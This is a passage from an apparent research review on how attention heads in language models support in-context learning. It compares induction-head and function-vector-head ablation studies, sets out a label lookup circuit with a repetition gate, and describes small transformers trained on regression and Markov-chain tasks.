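They gave every head an induction score, based on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, which is Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect. They computed the function-vector score on 26 tasks and tested ablation on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt.

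In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, only 5% to 15% of the top heads were. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

This correlation can mislead an experimenter who removes many heads. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20. A function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction ranks about 80th, so removing the top 20 induction heads leaves it in place, but removing the top 100 takes it out too. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, the two sets overlapped more, and the effect of removing induction heads came closer to that of removing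 function-vector heads.

They therefore repeated the ablation, this time keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

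Crosbie and Shutova did not measure function-vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may have mattered because they were also function-vector heads. That could explain their result, but no one has shown this for their models or tasks. Most of the 45 tasks that Yin and Steinhardt drew on are familiar ones, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, whereas Crosbie and Shutova's largest effects came from arbitrary labels that appear in the prompt. An induction head could help a model retrieve "foo" from the prompt without helping it produce the capital of Italy. Settling the question would require repeating the foo/bar experiment without removing the function-vector heads.

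The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps the model give correct few-shot answers, which is close to what the ablation tests. The induction score comes from random tokens and has no such connection to few-shot answers, so using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The stronger finding is therefore that larger models can lose many of the heads that are best at copying tokens and still answer about as well as after losing random heads.

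### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt also measured token-loss difference on 10,000 texts, with the same exclusions. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither had much more effect than removing random heads. The larger models therefore show a crossed pattern:

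| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | Large drop | Smaller effect |
| Induction heads | About as little harm as random heads | Larger effect |

This explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who relied on token-loss difference. It is also good evidence that the two measures don't track a single ability. If function-vector heads were more important in general, removing them should have done more damage on both measures.

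The crossed pattern separates answering by example from the benefit of context in ordinary text, but it doesn't divide few-shot learning itself into two abilities, recognising a task and learning one.

An ablation can also make a model's predictions much worse while barely changing the token-loss difference, because the difference stays the same if the loss rises equally at both positions.

### Heads that change during training

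The scores may be correlated because many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through eight training checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

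They suggest that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that function-vector heads replace them because they work better. They also consider that the heads might perform both functions at once, with induction scores falling because the heads divide their attention. They find this less convincing because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still hurts few-shot performance a lot. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every function-vector head has to start by copying.

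These observations also don't show that a model must learn to copy before it can form function vectors. Sahin and colleagues' model developed few strong induction heads, yet it learned to produce new answers from demonstrations at about the same time as an ordinary model. But in Yin and Steinhardt's data, few-shot accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must have supported it at first. Candidates include copying and learning which labels a prompt allows.

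### Copying tokens and copying words

Yin and Steinhardt's induction score is measured on random tokens, which have no meaning together, so it can't detect every kind of copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy tokens from heads that copy whole words. The bird name "waxwing", for example, might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A token copier would retrieve them one at a time, while a word copier would retrieve the whole word's meaning at once.

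To find both kinds, they used a prompt in which a random sequence is followed by a word and then repeats. They saved a head's output just before the word was due again and inserted it at the same place in a prompt without the earlier sequence. With $c_2$ for the second token of a word and $r_1$ for the first token of a random sequence, the scores are

$$\text{word score} = \text{mean}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{head inserted}) - P(c_2)\big]$$

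$$\text{token score} = \text{mean}\big[P(r_1 \mid \text{head inserted}) - P(r_1)\big]$$

The word score uses the second token because a head that transfers the whole word should make "ax" more likely before the model has processed "w". The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked high on both. The heads that scored highest on token copying attended to the next token, while those that scored highest on word copying attended to the end of the next word.

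Feucht and colleagues then removed the best heads of each kind and tested the models on lists. Each prompt contained ten words followed by a second list, which repeated the words or gave their translations, synonyms or antonyms. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows:

| Task | Token copiers removed | Word copiers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |
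| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

This is a proper double dissociation, with both kinds of head tested in the same way on both kinds of task. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, removing word copiers also hurt meaning-based tasks more than literal copying, but the results of removing token copiers were less clear. The separation was also weaker in a control with single-token words, where token copiers may be able to help with meaning-based tasks.

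The models can still copy English words after either ablation because each set of heads can do it alone. In longer texts, the two sets contribute differently. With 32 token copiers removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact expression that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may see "canary" and say "parrot".

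These results separate two kinds of copying, but they don't divide in-context learning as a whole. They also limit the negative finding about induction heads, because a test with random tokens selects heads that copy tokens. Heads that copy words are closer to Olsson and colleagues' idea of fuzzy copying, and they could contribute to few-shot tasks even if the token-copying heads hardly do.

### Knowing the labels and choosing between them

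Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model with heads removed chose the wrong label or produced a word that isn't a label. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, look for the heads responsible for each part of the answer. They use "task recognition" to mean identifying the possible labels, which this report calls label-space recognition.

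Their scores use the fact that a model has an output vector $w_y$ for every word $y$. The better the final hidden state matches $w_y$, the more likely the word becomes. For a head with output $a$ and a set of possible labels $Y$, let $P_Y a$ be the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. With $y^*$ for the correct label, the two scores are

$$\text{label-space score} = \lVert P_Y a \rVert, \qquad \text{choice score} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \ne y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P_Y a \rVert}$$

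The label-space score measures how much of the head's output relates to the labels as a group. The choice score, which Yang, Cho and Inoue call a task-learning score, measures how strongly that part of the output favours the correct label over the others.

Suppose the label vectors for "positive" and "negative" are perpendicular and have length one, and the correct answer is "positive". A head that adds 3 to each label has a label-space score of about 4.2 and a choice score of 0. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" scores about 1.4 on both. The first head helps the model answer with a label, and the second helps it choose the correct label.

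Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, using eight demonstrations. Induction heads were mainly among the heads for label-space recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, about 20% from the top on the label-space score but only about 50% from the top on the choice score, as expected by chance.

They then removed the top 3% of each kind of head and measured how often the models answered with any of the labels in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, removing label-space heads reduced this rate from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing choice heads reduced the rate by only about 10%, while accuracy fell by about 30%. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing label-space heads.

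An answer outside the label set can't be correct, so accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are labels. A model that stops answering with labels therefore loses accuracy even if it still ranks the correct label above the others. The results show that a model can lose part of its ability to choose between labels while still recognising them, but they don't show that it can lose recognition and keep the ability to choose. A researcher could test this by removing the label-space heads and checking whether the model still gives the correct label a higher probability than the wrong ones.

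Crosbie and Shutova scored answers this way, counting only the probabilities of the possible labels. Their models could not lose points by answering with an unrelated word, yet removing induction heads brought accuracy on some tasks close to chance. The removed heads must therefore have contributed to the choice between "foo" and "bar". This conflicts with the idea that induction heads only help the model recognise the label space, unless function-vector heads among those removed were responsible.

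Yang, Cho and Inoue also ran two tests with altered demonstrations. When they scrambled the letters of the texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing choice heads had little effect on performance, but removing label-space heads still greatly reduced it. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing label-space heads had little effect, while removing choice heads still reduced performance. They take this as evidence that the two sets of heads are independent. However, if the label-space heads recognised whatever labels a prompt allows, removing them should have reduced performance with "0" and "1" too. These heads may instead promote particular familiar words.

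The best heads to transplant also depended on the task. On classification, inserting the outputs of label-space heads into prompts without demonstrations restored accuracy to about the few-shot level, and choice heads helped less. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, a language model judge gave better ratings to the results from choice heads. A review can take many different forms, so knowing a fixed set of labels helps little.

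### Separating the inputs and matching the labels

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, examines what such heads do to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For two labels A and B, the separability of the hidden states $h_i$ along a direction $u$ is the share of queries that fall on the correct side:

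$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i \in A : u \cdot h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : u \cdot h_i < 0\}\Big)$$

The model's accuracy can't exceed the highest value of $S(u)$ over all directions. It reaches that limit only if the direction that best separates the queries matches the difference between the two label vectors, $w_A - w_B$, which is called alignment. If complaints and compliments differ only in a direction perpendicular to $w_A - w_B$, the model has the information to tell them apart but can't use it to choose the label.

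In Llama 2 70B, the queries were almost as separable without demonstrations as with eight, although accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. The model already distinguished the two kinds of text, and the demonstrations mainly improved alignment, connecting this distinction to the label words. This fits the recognition of familiar tasks well. With symbols such as "@" and "#" as labels, alignment rose much less and accuracy was lower.

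Yang, Cho and colleagues then set the outputs of the top 10% of certain heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Almost none |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Less separable |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Less aligned with the labels |

An accuracy of 2.50% is far below what guessing among the labels would give, so the model had almost stopped producing the right kind of answer. Removing each kind of head disrupts a different internal property, but a correct answer requires both. This is what we would expect if the two kinds of head carried out successive steps of one process, in which the model first distinguishes the inputs and then expresses the distinction in the labels.

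The drop to 2.50% seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads contribute little, but the two studies use the name "induction head" for sets of heads that may have little in common. Yang, Cho and colleagues chose their heads by attention on the task prompts themselves, counting a head as an induction head if the final colon attends to the words that followed earlier colons. Those words are the labels, so any head that attends to labels gets a high score, whether it copies them or uses them to build a task representation. Yang, Cho and colleagues also did not exclude function-vector heads from removal.

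### More induction without better few-shot learning

If induction heads limit few-shot performance, training a model to develop more of them should improve that performance. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters either on natural text alone or on natural text with added copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At first, an exercise preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell to zero during training. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

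In the two smaller models, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and these appeared in earlier layers. At one billion parameters, induction activity was earlier and broader in the model trained only on natural text. Few-shot scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly differed. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the exercises made little difference in the smaller models, and the largest model did better without them.

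Removing induction heads changed the scores on these simple tasks by the following percentages of their original values:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With exercises: induction heads removed | With exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
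| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Models trained only on natural text depended more on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced several heads that can replace one another. A head's copying score therefore doesn't show how much the model depends on it.

Removing random heads improved the smallest model by 17%, so differences of this size can arise even if the removed heads have no special role. Sabry and Belz describe their ablation as removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, but each layer has only 12 to 24 heads and they removed at least one. They therefore removed one head per layer, which is about 8% of all heads in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. They also did not exclude function-vector heads. The exercises made the models somewhat worse at predicting natural text, which might have offset any benefit from better copying.

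### How the choice of heads affects the result

The studies that removed induction heads differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare directly:

| Study | How it found induction heads | Share removed | Function-vector heads protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | Repeated random tokens | 1% or 3% | No |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Repeated random tokens | 1% to 20% | Yes, in the main comparison |
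| Yang, Cho and colleagues | Attention on task prompts | 10% | No |
| Sabry and Belz | Copying score, one head per layer | About 4% to 8% | No |

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output of each head they removed with an average over their task prompts. An ablation's results could also depend on this choice, but their findings held when they used zeros or the output of another random head instead.

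Ranking heads by importance can also make two sets of heads look more or less alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers trained to predict the next step of simple proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The ten most important heads in the two models overlapped strongly when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random, and it was low when they compared connections instead of heads. If two tasks appear to share most of their heads, the overlap may therefore be partly due to the rule for breaking ties.

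Even a large, repeatable effect doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that causal claims about a model's internals rest on assumptions that researchers rarely state. For experiments that replace activations, they list three: the chosen components include every causal path, the intervention doesn't activate a dormant alternative, and the score measures the property in question. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section on such assumptions. They also found none in 30 further records, but they checked only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would seldom appear.

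The ablations of induction heads give reason to doubt each of these assumptions. The heads that Crosbie and Shutova ablated may have influenced answers through function vectors as well as copying. A model whose token-copying heads have been removed can still copy English words by another route. Which heads appear important can also depend on whether the measure is token-loss difference or few-shot accuracy.

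## Tracing a whole circuit: how the parts work together

If copying, recognition and task representations are alternative routes to an answer, a model that loses one can still use another, but if they are stages of one computation, losing any of them should prevent a correct answer. Removing groups of heads can't fully distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't show what one group passes to the next. Researchers have to trace the information from the demonstrations to the answer.

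### Two earlier outlines

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps by which a model classifies sentences. The model first encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, such as a colon. Attention heads then merge this encoding into the label token. At the query, later heads find labels whose sentences resemble the new one and copy those labels.

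The researchers tested these steps in Llama 3 8B by blocking attention between particular tokens in every layer. The model scored 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none.

| Connection blocked | Accuracy with four demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | 68.6% |
| From each demonstration's sentence to the token before its label | 38.0% |
| From that token to the label | 65.1% |
| From the labels to the end of the query | 58.3% |

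Blocking the merging step lowered performance by only 3.4 points, although Cho and colleagues call the circuit dominant. With the last connection blocked, the model still did better than without demonstrations, so it must have other routes. The researchers suggest several, including one in which the model predicts directly from its encoding of the query.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) kept only a few connections in Gemma-2 2B and tested whether these were enough for five tasks, such as naming capitals and matching people with sports. In the simplest circuit, each output token receives information from its own input, and the last token of the prompt receives information from all the outputs and the query. This circuit preserved at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation. Adding connections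 between demonstrations raised this to at least 90% on every task when the prompt had ten demonstrations.

The model therefore uses earlier demonstrations to interpret each new one before it combines them. This matters most when examples are ambiguous. "Put" is the same in the present and past tense, so a demonstration with it fits both copying and changing to the past tense. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model scored 95% and the simplest circuit 56%. The function-vector heads mostly belong to the combining step, so they are a late stage of this circuit rather than an alternative to it.

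One of their results is relevant to the distinction between recognizing a task and learning it. They changed what the last token read from the demonstrations so that inputs and outputs had the right types but were wrongly paired. The model failed on four tasks but kept more than 90% of its accuracy when matching people with sports. The same connections therefore carried the pairing on some tasks and only the types of input and output on another, though different heads within those connections could be involved.

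Bakalova and colleagues also found that the last token's attention to the outputs hardly depended on the query. This differs from Cho and colleagues' account, in which heads attend to examples similar to the query, but the tasks also differ. Every capital in a prompt illustrates the same operation, so the model can use them all, whereas only some of the labels in a sentiment prompt are right for a given query, so the model has to select among them.

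Larger models also work in stages. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1 70B name objects from descriptions. Heads in roughly the first half of the network read the demonstrations and built a set of directions in the hidden state, which later layers used. When Xu and colleagues corrupted the demonstrations and then restored only the part of the hidden state along those directions, around layer 40 of 80, they recovered about 90% of the lost log-probability. Deleting the same part hurt performance but didn't destroy it, so a model can work in successive stages and still have partly redundant routes.

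### A lookup table inside the prompt

Gao and Gao give the most detailed account so far of how the parts connect. They studied prompts of the foo/bar kind, about sentiment, topics and other simple distinctions, in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their account, the model turns the demonstrations into a lookup table:

1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy each sentence's class, such as complaint or compliment, to the label that follows it.
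2. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the query.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers look for labels marked with the same class and copy them.
4. The last layers turn the copied labels into a prediction.

Each label token then holds the class, which the readers use as a key to find the label, and the label's identity, which they copy as the value.

Gao and Gao measure the effect of an intervention on the margin:

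$$M = \ln p(\text{correct label}) - \ln p(\text{other label})$$

The margin is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A margin of 1 nat means the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and 2 nats means about 7.4 times. At zero the two labels are equally probable, and below zero the wrong label is more probable.

Most of the experiments use pairs of prompts that are identical token for token except in one place. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout lowered Qwen's margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats. Moving all the keys and values at the label tokens from the swapped prompt into the original reproduced this drop exactly. As Gao and Gao point out, that would happen even in an untrained transformer, since the two prompts differ only at those tokens. The informative tests move only some of the activations. In the eight readers that distinguish the classes most sharply,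 the keys and values had these effects:

| Difference between the two prompts | Keys moved | Values moved |
|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped throughout | +0.56 nats | −2.16 nats |
| A sentence replaced by one of the other class | −0.55 nats | +0.10 nats |

This is a double dissociation, with all four results reported. But the two things it separates, the class and the label, are both needed for a single lookup. A double dissociation inside a model is therefore compatible with one ability.

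As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats, so the effect depended on the sentence's class rather than its exact content. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such controls are necessary. Quirke moved the output of an important head in a Qwen model from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head had therefore carried general context rather than a specific operation. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a transfer of addition.

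The evidence for the writer heads is weaker than the evidence for the keys and values. Removing six of them did no more harm than removing six random heads, so the evidence for them comes only from experiments that moved activations. The effect of changing a sentence also varied between models, from −2.87 nats in Qwen to only −0.33 in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama, on a larger set of prompts.

### Reading only when a label repeats

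Gao and Gao point out that a model that always looked up a label would make many errors, because ordinary text seldom includes demonstrations. In Qwen, a signal at the final arrow controls whether the readers look up a label. It turns them on when some label in the prompt has occurred at least twice. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% of the time with two, and 96% of the time with six.

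This gate works because attention weights have to add up to one. A reader with nothing to look up still needs somewhere to put its attention, and these heads put it on the first token of the prompt. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ match the query's class. If non-matching labels have a score of 0, matching ones a score of $L$ and the first token a score of $S$, the share of attention on matching labels is

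$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

where $r$ stands for all other positions. Take two matching labels out of four, with $L = 2$, $S = 4$ and $r = 0$. The matching labels then receive 21% of the attention. If the gate lowers $S$ to 1, they receive 76%. When Gao and Gao added the gate signal to prompts without repeated labels, $S$ fell relative to $L$ by between 1.75 and 3.65 nats in three readers.

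Sixteen heads in the early layers detect the repetition. Removing them lowered the gate signal from +18.3 to −0.3, but prompts in which no label repeats have a signal of about −21. About half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt therefore comes from somewhere else, and Gao and Gao don't know where. They also found that only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passes through the search vectors of the twenty main readers. The gate is weaker in Llama, which still answered with a label 67% of the time when no label repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen.

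To find out why a model would develop a gate, Gao and Gao trained small transformers on a similar task. A gate appeared only when the training data made it a mistake to look up labels that had not repeated.

With constants fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations, the formula for $m$ predicted attention fairly well for prompts with one label per class, but failed for prompts with eighteen demonstrations. In the longer prompts, adding matching labels mostly spread a fixed amount of attention over more labels. This could help explain why further demonstrations eventually stop making a model more certain, as Kossen and colleagues observed.

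### Heads that oppose the latest label

The readers attend more to recent labels, which would make the answer depend on the order of the demonstrations. A group of 24 heads in Qwen corrects for this by pushing against the most recent label. Removing these heads nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for removing random heads. The model then tended to favor whichever label came last.

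These heads resemble the cancellers that Wang found in Pythia models. Their function is clearer here, but their origin is not. Gao and Gao expected further training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen these heads, because recency does more harm in such prompts. Instead, the heads' effect stayed the same and the readers became about three times as important.

### How complete the circuit is

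No single head is essential to this lookup. Removing any one head in Qwen caused a loss of at most 0.14 nats, whereas removing twenty readers together caused a loss of 0.74 and removing twenty random heads caused none. Gao and Gao attribute this to the heads' limited output, since no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore requires at least seven heads. Removing the seven with the largest direct contributions should have caused a loss of 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured loss was 0.16, with an error range that included zero.

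The links between the parts are also incomplete. Replacing the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs from a prompt with the opposite answer reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen and about half in Llama.

In the broadest test, Gao and Gao kept the outputs of 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads at the final arrow and replaced the rest with outputs from another prompt. With arbitrary symbols as labels, the margin rose from 0.55 to 1.44 nats, a sufficiency score of 2.6, where 1 means the kept heads exactly reproduce the original margin. The score exceeds 1 because the replaced heads, on balance, normally lower the margin. The test leaves the label tokens untouched, so it covers how the model reads the table but not how it writes it.

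### Where copying and function vectors fit in

The readers work like induction heads, except that they match a class rather than a token. This is close to the fuzzy copying that Olsson and colleagues suspected, but the circuit also shows how earlier layers prepare the feature that the match depends on, which their hypothesis left out. In the prompt where one complaint about soup has the label "foo" and all the others have "bar", class-matching readers should favour "bar" if the query repeats the soup sentence, although heads that copy exact matches might favour "foo".

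The connection to function vectors is looser. Two heads just before the readers write a compact code for the query's class, and they account for 40% of the effect of changing that class in Qwen. Gao and Gao consider this code the same kind of object as a function vector. Both come from a few heads at the end of the prompt, and later heads use both. But a function vector specifies a task and stays the same for every query, while this code varies with the query's class, such as complaint or compliment. Averaging over many queries, as Todd and colleagues do, would blur the difference between classes. This circuit stores the mapping from class to label across the label tokens, and the readers read it again for each query.

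Another circuit combines the two ideas more closely. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums with every answer one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so that the correct continuation of "3+3=" is 7. In Gemma-2 9B, some heads detect that each answer differs from the ordinary sum. At the new sum, other heads attend to the earlier answers, as induction heads would, but they contribute "add one" instead of a token. Each of these heads supplies part of the operation; for example, one promotes the number above the ordinary answer, while another suppresses the ordinary answer.

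Disabling six of these heads returned the model to normal addition and cut the rate of shifted answers from 86% to 0%. The heads carry a task representation, yet in Llama 2 they don't overlap with the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified. Ye and colleagues suggest that the heads they studied sit in later layers because the extra step comes after the addition.

Wessel found a similarly abstract stage in the circuit for three-word patterns. For the ABA rule in Llama-3.1-8B, activations from the heads that predict the next variable raised accuracy on one-demonstration prompts to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. The retrieval heads then had to fetch the actual word.

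Within a given task, the mechanisms in these circuits seem to work as successive stages rather than as alternatives, since copying often completes what a more abstract step has begun. However, the stages differ between tasks. The model has to select among labels for a sentiment prompt, combine all the examples for a capital prompt, and perform an operation whose result need not appear in the prompt for the shifted sums.

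### When the labels have meanings of their own

Words such as "positive" and "negative" bring a semantic prior into the answer. To separate its influence from that of the demonstrations, Gao and Gao ran each prompt with ordinary labels and again with the same labels flipped. In both cases they counted the label supported by the demonstrations as correct. Half the sum and half the difference of the two margins give

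$$R = \frac{M_{\text{ordinary}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{ordinary}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The margin with flipped labels is therefore $R - P$. In four base models of the Qwen3 family, the values in nats were as follows:

| Parameters | $R$ | $P$ | Margin with flipped labels | Combined effect of heads that hold back word meaning |
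|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 4.03 |

Both parts grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster. In the smallest model they cancel out, while in the largest the demonstrated label is nearly three times as probable as the other. Gao and Gao found readers, opposing heads and a working gate at every size. The ability to follow flipped labels, which Wei, Lu and colleagues saw emerge only in large models, may therefore require only a change in the balance between existing components.

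The cause of the shift in balance is less certain. Gao and Gao point to the heads in the last column, because their combined effect rises with the flipped-label margin at every size. But the combined effect of the readers also rises at every step, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats, and four models are too few to tell which matters more. Cho and colleagues had instead proposed that larger hidden states leave more room to keep a label's meaning separate from its sentence's content. They inferred this from the models' dimensions and did not test it directly.

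Instruction tuning strengthened both parts in the four-billion-parameter model, to 7.30 nats for $R$ and 6.75 for $P$, but they still nearly cancel when the labels are flipped. This is consistent with Krishna Kumar's result for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose answers to film reviews split almost evenly between the two mappings.

Any pair of margins can be split into $R$ and $P$, so the formulas don't themselves imply two mechanisms. In the one-process formula from the prompt experiments, for example, $P$ would correspond to the fixed support from the labels' meaning and $R$ to the accumulated support from the demonstrations. Evidence for separate parts has to come from interventions.

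Gao and Gao conclude that the part that follows word meaning lies outside their circuit. When they removed the MLPs outside it, the margin fell by 3.8 nats with ordinary word labels and 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. However, the margin with word labels started about three times as large, so the proportional loss was similar.

A result from the instruction-tuned model also complicates this conclusion. Keeping only the circuit's 189 heads at the final arrow left $P$ at least roughly intact, whereas keeping 189 random heads removed most of it. Some heads in the circuit must therefore support the semantic prior as well. This is plausible because a model has to identify the query as a complaint before it can label it either "negative" or "bar".

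There is better evidence that $P$ can change without $R$. In the same model, removing the heads outside the circuit in layers 16 to 27 raised $P$ by 4.93 nats and lowered $R$ by only 0.27. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that lowers $R$ without changing $P$.

### New labels for familiar classes

The lookup works only for distinctions that the model already represents. Gao and Gao tried rules based on the third letter of a word, on digits, and on parity (whether a number is odd or even). The models did not represent these properties in a form that the readers could use, and adding demonstrations did not help. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy on parity rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could use the class once it was present.

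Foo/bar prompts therefore fall between recognising a task and learning one. The pairing of "bar" with complaints is new, but the model could already tell complaints from compliments. This agrees with Yang, Cho and colleagues, who found that demonstrations mainly connect an existing distinction to the labels.

This doesn't show that all learning from demonstrations is lookup. De Wynter's much larger models did fairly well on the even-zeros task, which also depends on parity. Those models may represent parity better or use a different procedure. Gao and Gao's main account covers tasks with two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations, in models with no more than eight billion parameters. In all their prompts, the readers could copy the correct label, so the circuit can't explain how a model produces "Rome" after seeing only Paris and Tokyo.

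## Training small transformers: when retrieval and generalisation use different circuits

Nobody can list all the tasks in a large language model's pretraining data. When the model learns to label complaints "bar", it may be acquiring a mapping or running a procedure it already had, and its answers look the same either way. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, so they know which tasks the model has seen and can test it on a new one. They can also calculate how an ideal predictor would answer if it chose among the training tasks, and how it would answer using the prompt alone.

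### From regression to Markov chains

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list of eight hidden weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs. With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like a predictor that averages the training tasks according to how well they fit the examples, and it failed on new tasks. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data moved the model towards ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the examples alone. The model then solved new tasks almost as well as possible, but its predictions on its training tasks were slightly worse.

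In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. They could describe the model's predictions as a mixture of four algorithms, whose shares changed with the number of training chains, the amount of training and the length of the prompt. They concluded that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms rather than a single capability. Their evidence came mostly from the model's predictions, so it did not establish whether the four algorithms had separate circuits.

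### Four ways to predict the next state

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy looked for those circuits. They drew K chains at random, each with ten states, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences from them. A chain is a table $T$ in which $T(a,b)$ is the probability that state $b$ follows state $a$. The four algorithms differ in what they read from the sequence and in whether they use the stored chains:

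| | Generalising | Memorising |
|---|---|---|
| From single states | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred so far | Finds the stored chain that best fits how often each state occurs |
| From pairs of states | Predicts what has followed the current state so far | Finds the stored chain that best fits which state follows which |

"Memorising" here means memorising the chains. Each sequence is new, so even a memorising model has to infer from the prompt which chain produced it.

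For pairs, the two ideal predictors are easy to write down. Let $N_{ab}$ be the number of times $b$ has followed $a$ in the sequence, and $N_a$ the number of times anything has followed $a$. If the current state is $a$, then

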